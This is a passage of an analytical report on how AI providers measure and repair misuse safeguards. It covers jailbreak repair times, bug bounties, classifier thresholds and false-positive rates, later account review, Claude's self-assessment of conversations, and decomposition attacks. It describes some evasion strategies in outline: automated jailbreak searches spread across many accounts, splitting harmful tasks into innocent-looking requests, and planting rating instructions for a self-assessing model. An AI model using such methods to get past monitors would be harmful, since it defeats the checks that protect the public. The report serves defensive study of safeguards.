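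OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 have the same limitation. After the company made changes, the success rate of its best automated attack fell from 10% to zero, but that result applies only to that attack. OpenAI also worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

OpenAI tested whether Astra's robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks by using attackers it had kept out of training. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets came from an attacking model whose prompts OpenAI had not used for training. In a separate test, other attackers kept out of training could read the model's replies and adjust their next attempt. Astra did better than earlier models in both cases. The tests covered the main model's trained refusals without the classifiers, but the same approach would suit a retrained classifier.

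The fixed sets also show why old attacks make a new defence look stronger than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says it had told the attacking models to defeat its earlier models, so the low scores were expected.

Anthropic could produce a retrained classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. Most of the delay therefore comes before and after retraining, while the attack is still undiscovered or the new classifier has not yet been released.

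The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On biology questions from GPQA, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, an increase of about a fifth. Anthropic attributes this to more blocking of general biology and believes adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would largely fix it. Without that fix, four rounds of retraining would double the rate if each raised it by the same proportion. These are difficult exam questions, so the percentages would be much lower on ordinary traffic, but a working biologist may well ask similar ones.

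SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, found a similar trade-off when it compared two of OpenAI's systems. On SecureBio's test, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. Much else changed between the two systems, so these increases cannot be attributed to retraining alone.

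Rapid repair also depends on the provider running the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its filters, and the developer can't update those copies. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

### Learning about attacks from outside

Retraining can start only once the provider knows about an attack. Bug bounties and threat intelligence are two ways of finding out.

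A bounty can keep running for as long as the model is in service, unlike a test before launch. Anthropic's bounty paid $1,500 to $26,000 in 2025. A bounty can also show whether slower review works. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the bounty systems and see whether they identified the people getting past the filters. The company knows who those people are, so it can count the ones its monitoring misses, which it can't do with real attackers. But participants have no reason to hide from the monitoring, so the count may make the monitoring look more effective than it is.

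A bounty misses the jailbreaks that people keep to themselves or sell, so Anthropic pays threat-intelligence companies to watch public forums and black markets. These companies also look for stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model. A key from a vetted laboratory would be especially valuable because an attacker could use it, without a jailbreak, to reach a model that lacks the usual filters.

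Watching the black market also helps Anthropic set its rewards. If universal jailbreaks sell there for more than the bounty pays, the bounty program is probably missing some of the best ones. Anthropic listed higher payments as a possible response. AISI says it has also worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how far the established system for reporting software flaws could be used for AI safeguards.

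These methods are part of the reason for Anthropic's forecast that a public universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten. The company's public report contains no calculation behind the forecast, which amounts to a claim about two lengths of time:

share of days with a jailbreak = D / (D + G)

D is the number of days from a jailbreak's publication to its repair, and G is the number of days from that repair until the next jailbreak appears. If D is five, G must be at least 20 to keep the share of days with an unrepaired public jailbreak to one in five, and at least 45 to keep it to one in ten. If D is one, G must be at least four or nine, respectively. If repairs take between one and ten days, the same forecast of that share could describe a system that people break every week or one that they break every few months.

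Checking the forecast would require a dated record of when each public jailbreak appeared and stopped working. AISI's results do not provide one, because its testers report their methods privately to the developers. The forecast also excludes jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves, which Anthropic treats as a separate and less likely danger. Filters can also fail without a jailbreak. Anthropic said it would regard an outage of the output classifiers that let harmful answers through as somewhat worse than a period with a public jailbreak.

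With a five-day repair time, an attacker could wait for a jailbreak to appear and then ask dozens of questions before it stopped working, so he would not lose 80% or 90% of his opportunities even if the forecast is right. The interruptions would hurt him more if he needed advice on problems that came up later in the laboratory, because he would have to wait for another jailbreak or find one himself. Anthropic considers this kind of project the most likely.

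### Acting on the search for a jailbreak

In 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team sending a model thousands of automated prompts before it complied. On a live service, such attacks could therefore defeat a filter that judges one message at a time, but they would probably trigger many flags.

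A provider therefore has a chance to act before the search succeeds. Suppose a search takes 5,000 prompts and the classifier flags 30% of them, or 1,500. If the provider closes an account after 50 flags, the attacker needs about 30 accounts to finish. If each new account also takes a day to set up, the search takes a month instead of an afternoon.

A provider that keeps the failed prompts can also generate variants of them and retrain its classifier while the attacker is still searching. Anthropic's figures suggest that training and evaluation could take less than three hours. The attacker would then face a classifier that had changed since his last attempt.

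This works only if the provider can connect attempts from different accounts, since real actors have returned after bans. The provider would have to look for similar prompts across accounts, which requires keeping records that a zero-data-retention contract may rule out.

After an attacker finds a way past the classifier and moves to a clean account, the provider's best evidence against him may be on the accounts he abandoned.

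## Measurements of wrong blocks and threshold tuning on live traffic

A provider that tightens its classifier against a new attack needs to know how the change affects ordinary users. Red-teaming can't show this, because red-teamers are trying to get forbidden requests through. The provider has to run the classifier on real customer traffic and find out how many of the flagged requests were harmless.

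### Samples, shadow runs and labels

The easiest method is to run the classifier on a random sample of past conversations. This doesn't block any user's answer, but a small sample gives a poor estimate of anything rare. If a classifier flags one conversation in 2,000, a sample of 5,000 contains 2.5 flags on average, and about 8% of such samples contain none.

In a shadow deployment, the classifier scores live traffic as it arrives, but users get their answers as usual. On a large service it can score millions of exchanges, so the measured flag rate has little sampling error. Live traffic also includes long documents and search results, which a set of test questions may lack.

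The main drawback of a shadow run is that users cannot react to a classifier that blocks nothing. Once the classifier starts blocking, a biologist may rephrase a blocked question and trigger another flag. If half of all blocked users try twice more and the classifier flags both attempts, the number of flags doubles. An older filter can also distort a shadow run, because the new classifier cannot score the rest of an answer that the older filter has stopped.

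A provider can also test its safeguards by replaying a known incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI says that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards it was using in production at the time would have prevented the break-in. Such a test covers one attack that the provider already understands, and it does not measure how much harmless work the same safeguards would block.

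People still have to label the flags that all these methods produce. Suppose a shadow run covers ten million exchanges and flags 5,000, or 0.05%. Reviewers label a random sample of 400 flagged exchanges and judge 80 harmful. Precision is about 20%, give or take four percentage points, so roughly 4,000 of the 5,000 flags are wrong. The false-positive rate is about 0.04%.

The reviewers' instructions can greatly change this result. Anthropic's biology filter for Fable 5 deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin. If 200 of the 400 labelled flags fell within such a margin, precision would be 70% when reviewers judged whether the block followed the policy, but still 20% when they judged whether the user was likely to cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that experts do not fully agree on where the policy line should be for research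 with both peaceful and harmful uses, so even careful reviewers may label the same flag differently.

A language model can label far more flags than people can, so fewer employees have to read customers' conversations. But if the labelling model resembles the classifier, the two may make the same mistakes, which would make the measured precision too high.

### Anthropic's rates on real traffic

Anthropic's two papers on constitutional classifiers give seven figures from live traffic. The last four come from systems that the company later compared in red-team tests.

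| System | Subject | Result on traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | About 44% refused |
| Improved classifiers | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% refused |
| Improved classifiers | Chemical weapons only | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points |
| Rebuilt input and output classifiers | CBRN weapons | 0.073% refused |
| Exchange classifier | CBRN weapons | 0.038% refused |
| Two-stage cascade | CBRN weapons | 0.036% refused |
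| Final system with probe | CBRN weapons | 0.05% flagged |

The 0.38-point increase comes from 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations from free and Pro users. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant, which is plausible if the researchers compared two overall refusal rates. For example, if the model without classifiers refused 2% of conversations, two separate samples of 5,000 would differ by at least 0.38 points about one time in five by chance.

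Comparing the same answers with and without the classifiers would be more informative, because a classifier can only add refusals. If the classifiers added 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the true increase would be about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. But if the main model wrote a new answer for each run, random changes in its own refusals would add noise to the comparison.

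The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls it substantially lower than the earlier 0.38%, but the two numbers measure different things.

The earlier study sampled conversations, while the later paper gives the share of queries flagged, and a conversation can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 0.4% of eight-query conversations would contain at least one flag, slightly more than the earlier study's 0.38%. Flags tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the real figure would be lower, but a comparison that ignores the difference in units could exaggerate the improvement severalfold.

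The earlier figure also counts only refusals that the classifiers added. If the main model would have refused a request anyway, a classifier block does not raise the total, but it does count towards a flag rate. The later figure therefore looks worse than it is. Its wider scope has the same effect, because the classifiers behind the 0.38 points covered only chemical weapons.

Both numbers may include harmful requests that were correctly blocked, and neither paper reports how many, so neither number is a false-positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 1.74% in the table a false-positive rate, which treats nearly all the refused requests as harmless. This is probably close to correct when misuse is rare. A flag rate also limits how high the false-positive rate can be. Even if every flag in the shadow deployment was wrong, the false-positive rate over all traffic was barely above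 0.05%.

The rate can be much higher for particular users. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

The table also gives a different picture of the redesign from the one in the later paper's summary, which sets the new 0.05% against the old 0.38%. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design already refused only 0.073% of traffic. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused less than the final system, which flagged about 39% more than the cascade did. The final system's clearest advantage is therefore its much lower computing cost. (A caption in the paper attributes all four rates to the first week after deployment, while the main text attributes the final system's to the shadow month, so even the last four figures may not be strictly comparable.)

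### A threshold after launch

Providers have published examples of most of the steps by which they set and revise a threshold, although the examples come from different systems.

| Step | Published example |
|---|---|
| Set the threshold on public chats | Anthropic, with classifiers that refuse 0.1% of WildChat |
| Run the classifier in shadow | Anthropic, in December 2025 |
| Release it and count refusals | Anthropic, in the first week of service |
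| Label samples of live traffic | OpenAI, in its moderation work of 2022 |
| Adjust by subject | Anthropic, with its August 2026 revision for biology |
| Adjust by product or customer | OpenAI, with looser limits for vetted customers |
| Recalibrate for a new model | OpenAI, with new activation probes for each model |

WildChat contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT. A developer can test classifiers on it before launch, without reading its customers' messages. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, Anthropic's researchers used it alongside OR-Bench, a set of prompts that tests whether a model refuses too often. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench,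 and the false-positive rate on single-turn WildChat conversations could be at most 5%.

A classifier's refusal rate on public chats only roughly predicts its rate on live traffic. Anthropic set both its rebuilt old system and its exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public chat dataset. On live traffic, they refused 0.073% and 0.038% respectively, so one rate was nearly twice the other. Claude's users may ask different questions from the people in WildChat, and they often supply much longer documents. A shadow run can reveal such a gap before anyone is blocked.

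After release, the provider has to find examples worth labelling. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its moderation tool, which detects hate, violence and similar content. OpenAI used a form of active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the examples that people label next. It combined random samples of production traffic with examples that the classifier scored as likely violations or could not classify confidently. Reviewers found many more violations this way than they would have in a purely random sample, and OpenAI could train the next version on them. The random samples could still turn up violations that the classifier missed.

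In a cascade, the exchanges that the second classifier clears are a useful place to look for missed misuse. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic overall, so the second classifier cleared about 54,500 of every million exchanges. If all the missed misuse were among these, a reviewer would find it about 18 times as often there as in a random sample of unflagged traffic. But any attack that fooled the probe would be among the other 945,000 exchanges.

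Labelled flags then show where an adjustment would help. Suppose, in another invented example, that a classifier flags 5,000 of ten million exchanges, and that 4,000 of those flags are among the 100,000 exchanges about biology. The flag rate is 4% for biology and about 0.01% for everything else. Raising the threshold for biology until the classifier flags 1% of those exchanges would remove 3,000 flags and cut the overall rate from 0.05% to 0.02%. It would also weaken the filter in the subject where the provider most fears misuse.

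Setting different limits for different customers can avoid part of this trade-off. With GPT-5, OpenAI announced a programme that would give vetted life-science customers detailed answers about research with both peaceful and harmful uses, while still blocking help with weapons. OpenAI considers a customer's biosafety, security controls and intended use before granting access. For Astra, OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first, then extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Vetted scientists can then get answers to questions that would seem suspicious coming from a stranger, but students and independent researchers who cannot pass the vetting do not benefit.

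Moving a safeguard to another product can change its flag rate even if the classifier stays the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards for that general-purpose model built on those for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Programmers probably ask about software vulnerabilities more often than the general public does. A threshold chosen on coding traffic could therefore produce a lower flag rate in a general chat service, and the drop would not be evidence that the classifier had become more accurate.

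A new main model can also shift the scores, for example by writing longer and more detailed answers. OpenAI trains new activation probes for each model but has sometimes reused other safeguards. For GPT-5, it reused the monitors from its earlier ChatGPT agent and relied on their existing test results, with no additional testing. This saved time, and the monitors read text, which both models produce in much the same form. But GPT-5 was also the first model with these biology safeguards that OpenAI offered to outside developers, so the users had changed as well as the model.

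In August 2026 OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with the same set of safeguards, while the July versions remained in use in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI may still have changed the thresholds. If it kept them, it would need separate flag rates for the July and August versions to tell whether the update had changed how often users were blocked.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

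Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreaks and harmful content, while OpenAI's screens for a topic. A harmless biology question is therefore supposed to reach OpenAI's second stage, which has to do nearly all the sorting of legitimate biology from dangerous biology.

On GPT-5, the second stage is a reasoning model that applies a written classification of biological content. The main categories are help with weapons, "high risk" research and "low risk" research. Help with weapons includes help evading the checks companies make before manufacturing DNA. High-risk research covers any meaningful help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, even for a purpose such as a vaccine. General scientific explanations are low risk. The system checks the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answer in all GPT-5 Thinking traffic.

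| Monitor | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Tell biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell weapons help and high-risk research from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI originally obtained these results for ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and work with files. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) appeared three weeks before the GPT-5 card.

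The topic classifier's precision matters little to users. About a quarter of the conversations it passes on are not about biology, but these only get an unnecessary second check. Its misses are more serious, as in any cascade, because the second stage never sees them. If the two stages failed independently, the system would catch about 80% of the harmful cases. The true figure may be higher, because a request for help with a weapon is probably easier to recognise as biology than the average biology question.

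The reasoning monitor's precision affects users, but the 64.7% measured in testing can't be applied to live traffic. OpenAI built the test from borderline research questions and from jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Precision also depends on the share of examples that are harmful. A precision of 64.7% means the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless examples if half the test was harmful, or about 15% if a quarter was. Ordinary biology questions are presumably much easier to clear than the test's harmless examples, but harmful questions are also much rarer in live traffic, so live precision could be higher or lower.

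A flag counts as correct in this test if the policy treats the request as high risk, even if the user is not malicious. For example, blocking a vaccine researcher who asks for detailed help with modifying a virus counts as a success. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to get high recall and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. It also considers over-refusal more likely than under-refusal where the policy is unclear.

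A few months earlier, OpenAI had published a much higher figure. In April 2025 it introduced a reasoning monitor for biological and chemical risks with its o3 and o4-mini models. Red-teamers had spent about a thousand hours testing and marked 309 conversations as unsafe. When OpenAI simulated the monitor's blocking on these conversations, it missed four, a recall of 98.7%. Given the sample size, the true recall for similar conversations could be anywhere from about 96.7% to 99.6%.

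OpenAI states that its simulation did not include attackers who try a new strategy after a block, and that it relies on additional human monitoring for them. This is a serious limitation, because the red-teamers wrote these conversations without having to get past the monitor's blocks. If each new attempt independently had the same 1.3% chance of success, an attacker would need about 53 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who learned from each block would probably need fewer.

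The 98.7% also came without a matching figure for harmless conversations. A monitor that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%.

OpenAI's figures for its monitors in April, in August and in 2026, when it reported recall of 94.8% in biology for GPT-5.6, each come from a different test, so they don't show that the monitors got worse and then recovered. Tests that include the previous version's failures also become harder as the monitors improve, because the easy attacks drop out. A monitor could keep scoring about 85% on such tests for years while becoming much harder to beat. To measure progress, OpenAI would have to run the old and new monitors on the same examples, including some that neither version had helped to select.

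### Conservative launches and later changes in 2026

Developers can launch with a strict threshold and loosen it as they collect real traffic. OpenAI describes doing this with the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those on earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that they could create friction for benign users. In ChatGPT and Codex, users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, and OpenAI said it would keep reducing the effect on harmless work.

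A tenfold rise in blocks can reflect a tenfold rise in caught misuse only if the earlier safeguards missed at least nine tenths of it. Suppose the earlier safeguards caught a fifth of all misuse and the amount of misuse stayed the same. Even perfect safeguards could catch only five times as much as before, so at least half of the new blocks would be wrong. OpenAI's phrase "potentially harmful" may well include security work that is dangerous only in the wrong hands. If so, many of the additional blocks would follow the policy but still stop legitimate users.

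Anthropic also started Fable 5 with a strict biology filter and then loosened it. The August revision cut biology fallbacks by 85%, but that figure does not show whether the filter now misses dangerous requests more often. Comparing the old and new filters on the same red-team attacks would partly answer this.

Changes to the main model complicate these comparisons. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, on difficult requests drawn from production and red-teaming. That result concerns the model's own behaviour. If Astra agreed to answer 50 harmless requests that GPT-5.6 Sol had refused, and an unchanged classifier blocked 30 of them, users would gain only 20 answers and the classifier would add 30 more refusals than before.

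A provider that wants to know how often it turns away legitimate users has to measure the model and the classifiers together. It also has to measure them separately, because retraining the model will not fix a wrong block by a classifier.

### What different companies disclose

Anthropic's most useful disclosures about wrong blocks are shares of real traffic, while OpenAI's are recall and precision on difficult tests, so these numbers can't meaningfully rank the two companies. Anthropic's 0.05% is an upper limit on how many people the classifiers wrongly blocked, and it doesn't measure the share of real misuse they caught. OpenAI's 83.8% measures how a monitor handled hard cases and can't be used to work out how many ordinary users it stopped.

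Google DeepMind's figures for its Gemini probes also come from prepared prompts, so they do not measure the rate of wrong blocks in Gemini. They are more detailed in that Kramár and colleagues give separate error rates for long harmless prompts and for several kinds of attack.

Meta and Microsoft leave part of the decision to customers. Meta publishes Llama Guard, a family of classifiers that developers can download and run. Developers can measure the classifiers' error rates on their own traffic, but those rates would differ for developers with different users. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud service adjust how severe content must be before its filters act, so one customer's rate of wrong blocks is weak evidence of another's. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 gives the share of restricted biology and chemistry requests that its input filters missed in tests, which again measures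 recall rather than wrong blocks.

Disclosures would be easier to compare if they gave the flag rate for each subject, the number of flags that reviewers labelled, the rule reviewers used to label them, and whether the rate counts messages, conversations or accounts. Companies could publish all of this without revealing the threshold or the text of any request. They may still hesitate, because a high rate of wrong blocks would embarrass them and a very low flag rate might encourage attackers.

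### Misuse that traffic measurements miss

Labeling every flag would still leave the number of missed cases unknown. Changes in the flag rate are also hard to interpret. If the rate falls by half after a retuning, the classifier may have stopped wrongly flagging chemists, or chemists who kept getting blocked may have switched to another company's model. Attackers also stop producing flags once they find a working jailbreak.

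To tell these explanations apart, a provider can run the old classifier in shadow after the new one takes over. If the old classifier still flags as much traffic as before, the users have probably not changed and the retuning explains the drop. If it flags less, some of the people it used to flag have left or changed what they ask. The provider could check whether those accounts are still active, but that would not distinguish an attacker who has learned to reword his requests from a customer who has moved on to another subject.

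## Measurements of later review and account-level flags

A provider usually has to look at an account's activity over days or weeks to distinguish between an attacker who is rewording his requests and a customer with new interests. A filter that runs while the user waits can't do this, so providers use asynchronous review. A wrong flag in review can cause someone to lose their account, and review also requires the provider to keep, and sometimes read, private conversations.

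### From a flag to a decision

Review starts with slower classifiers, which process whole conversations or compare summaries of many conversations from one account. They usually flag far more cases as suspicious than people can read.

Suppose a provider handles ten million conversations a day, of which 10,000 involve misuse. A classifier with a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 7,800 of those 10,000 and about 99,900 harmless conversations. Fifty reviewers who each read 40 flagged conversations a day would get through 2,000, or less than 2% of the total flagged. If they picked them at random, they would find misuse in about 145.

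Reviewers can use a priority score to decide where to start. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 cases are serious and the classifier flags 94 of them. If the score ranks all 94 among the top 2,000, reviewers who open only those 2,000 see all 94 and leave 98% of the flags unopened. If half of the 94 rank below the top 2,000, the reviewers see only 47, although the classifier's recall is the same. A provider that reviews flags therefore needs to measure the ranking as well as the recall.

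A human investigator then checks whether the flag is right. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that people still add value at this stage "by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives." The investigator can dismiss the case, ask for more of the account's history, or restrict or close the account. A confirmed case can also become a training example for the real-time filters, which matters because closing one account doesn't stop the next person who tries the same method.

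Later review and account-level flags depend on having records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so one mistake weakened both the filters and the review meant to catch what they miss.

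### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

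Users do not see these assessments. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system covers a large part of Claude's traffic and every Claude model released since Fable 5. It only flags conversations for later review, and other safeguards do the blocking.

The method takes little compute because it reuses work that Claude has already done. As a language model reads a conversation, it computes numbers for every token and stores them in the KV cache (for "keys and values"), so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. When Claude finishes an answer, the cache already covers the conversation. For a 20,000-token conversation and a 50-token instruction, Claude processes only the 50 new tokens and writes a short verdict, while a separate classifier has to process all 20,000.

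Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in a Bangladeshi daily, reports that each check uses ten extra tokens and increases total computation by less than 2%. Ten tokens are too few for a category, a score and a full sentence, so Claude presumably writes the longer assessment only when it finds something suspicious. The article compares the 2% with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. That figure fits the constitutional classifiers of early 2025, but their successor adds only about 1% and can also block content. Self-assessment adds little computation for a model of Claude's size, but not clearly less than Anthropic's newer filters.

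Self-assessment also helps with disguised requests, which a small classifier may fail to decode even when the main model can. If the main model can decode a request well enough to answer it, it can probably also identify the subject. Zhang and colleagues point out that the assessments should improve as the models do.

When Claude assesses its own conversations, it may be judging one in which it was deceived. If a user has convinced Claude that he is running an authorised security test, his story is still in the conversation when Claude judges it. A user who knows about the system could also include instructions for how to rate him. A separate classifier reads the same text and can be fooled too, but a prompt that works on Claude will not necessarily work on a different model. Business Today reports that Anthropic expects self-assessment to miss some harmful activity, especially from people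 who try to get around it.

### What the 78% measures

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model with written instructions, and it costs more to run. These percentages measure agreement between the two classifiers, because measuring recall would require knowing which conversations were actually harmful.

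Agreement and recall can differ widely. In an invented example with 1,000 harmful conversations, the stronger classifier flags 700 of them and mistakenly flags 300 harmless ones. Self-assessment agrees with 780 of these 1,000 flags.

| | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations among the 780 shared flags | 480 | 700 |
| Harmful conversations that only self-assessment flags | 0 | 300 |
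| True recall of self-assessment | 48% | 100% |

Agreement is 78% both in the worst case, where self-assessment repeats all 300 of the stronger classifier's mistakes and finds none of the misuse that classifier missed, and in the best case, where self-assessment finds all the misuse.

The 1% false-positive rate may have the same problem. If the harmless labels also came from the stronger classifier, any harmful conversation that it missed but self-assessment flagged would count as a false positive. This can happen, since Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

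The agreement figures suggest that Anthropic can get most of the stronger classifier's flags at a much lower cost, and that the cheaper method misses relatively few of the conversations that seem most serious. Estimating recall would still require people to label some conversations that neither classifier flagged.

Prothom Alo also reports that the researchers tested Claude on unfamiliar kinds of harm by leaving examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data. Claude still detected 90% of these threats. It had presumably learned a great deal about fraud and hacking from its general training, so the result shows that it can apply this knowledge without practice in assessing such cases. A form of misuse that nobody has written about would be a harder test. The article gives no separate false-positive rate for the 90% result. The 90% could also be higher than the 78% simply because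 these examples were easier to recognise.

The misuse that self-assessment found in August included more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse, all linked to one customer, according to the same article. Recall can therefore depend heavily on whether incidents or customers are counted. If an older classifier had caught 9,000 of 10,000 other incidents but missed all of these, its recall per incident would fall from 90% to about 8%, but its recall per customer would hardly change.

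At a 1% false-positive rate, a person who has 300 conversations in a year can expect about three wrong flags, so a three-flag rule like the earlier one would suspend many innocent users if it counted flags over a whole year. A provider has to give more weight to serious flags, consider how close together the flags are, or have someone read the flagged conversations.

### Identifiers for the customers of customers

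Counting flags per account works poorly when the account belongs to a company whose app serves thousands of people. The user identifiers described earlier, which OpenAI calls safety identifiers, make it possible to count flags per user instead. OpenAI recommends but does not require them. It suggests making each one by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which turns it into a string of characters that does not reveal the original.

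If a teaching app has 5,000 biology students, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering a serious false alarm in any given week, the app would average about five false alarms a week, even though a single student would average one every 19 years or so. Without identifiers for individual students, OpenAI would see one organisation repeatedly asking dangerous questions about biology. Identifiers would let it see that the flags came from five different students, none of whom had a history of such requests.

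Identifiers also let OpenAI delay an individual user's answers when it suspects a violation, and block that user only when it has high confidence in one. The developer can have warnings and deactivation notices sent to its own support or investigation team, which may know things about the user that OpenAI does not.

This evidence is only as reliable as the developer's own sign-up process. OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, but an app that requires only an email address can do little to stop them. A dishonest developer could also invent a new identifier for every request. OpenAI can limit this by cutting off the whole organisation's access after repeated violations, whichever identifiers they carry. That penalty also gives honest developers a reason to watch their own users.

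The system has gaps even when everyone cooperates. Identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs or between sessions, so the app has to send the same identifier each time. A person who uses two apps may have a different identifier in each. OpenAI's guide describes blocking identifiers for suspicious biological or chemical activity, so this check may not cover fraud, although other checks may.

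### Experiments on harm spread over many requests

In a decomposition attack, an attacker avoids suspicious requests by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and combining the answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how much this helps attackers. They needed questions that a strong model would refuse and a weak one would get wrong, because otherwise an attacker could get the answer by asking one of the models directly.

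GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidate questions based on a public test of weapons-related knowledge. A question was kept if several strong models without strict safeguards gave the same answer, Claude refused to answer, and two weaker models answered wrongly at least four times out of five. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

In the attack, a small open model breaks a question into parts, sends them to the strong model and uses the replies to choose an answer. Each attack could make up to twelve calls to the strong model per question. The table shows the share of the 50 biology questions that attackers answered correctly. It includes the best result from four kinds of jailbreak and the result from an improved decomposition attack.

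| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

For the Claude models, decomposition worked about as well as the best jailbreak. The two methods differed most on GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best but still answered 48% of the smaller questions. Brown and colleagues also found that the smaller questions were much harder than jailbreak prompts to distinguish from harmless questions. Training a model to resist jailbreaks may therefore push attackers towards methods that are harder for a filter to detect.

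The questions were multiple-choice, so some of these successes are lucky guesses. If each question had four options, guessing alone would score 25%, and GPT-5's help would add about 26 percentage points. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% could also easily be off by several points. The attacker would send up to 600 requests to work through all 50 questions, which gives a monitor that follows one user much more evidence than any single request. Brown and colleagues report that such monitors show promise.

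That advantage disappears if the provider cannot tell which requests belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who send each part of a task from an identity that the service cannot connect to the others. The researchers built 91 harmful tasks out of 365 pieces of functionality and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. For example, ransomware and ordinary backup software both need code to list files and code to encrypt them.

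Three accounts that each ask for one piece of code might belong to three unrelated programmers or to one attacker who will combine the answers on his own computer. Sun and colleagues prove that no analysis of the provider's logs alone can distinguish these cases, even with a better classifier, because the logs would be identical in both.

A provider can still use patterns among ordinary users against an attacker who doesn't retry. If most people who want encryption code have long-standing accounts, the provider can block a request from a new account without affecting many honest users. If many honest users are also new, the provider has to treat them like the attacker. An attacker who can retry gradually learns what gets through. In one experiment, an attacker with a fixed approach completed 47.2% of tasks, while one that learned only from whether each request was allowed or blocked completed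 99.4%.

Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, including one with exact information about which piece of functionality each request would supply. To pass, a defence could block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

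These limits were generous by the standards of live services. If 1% of harmless requests were for one of the pieces, a defence could block about 0.5% of all harmless traffic, ten times the share that Anthropic's final classifier system flagged in its shadow deployment. However, the setting strongly favoured the attacker, because real accounts can require payment details, phone numbers or proof of employment. The paper concludes that effective defences need something beyond the requests, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for each new identity. Organisation-level penalties and customer vetting can provide some of this.

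### Review without keeping the data

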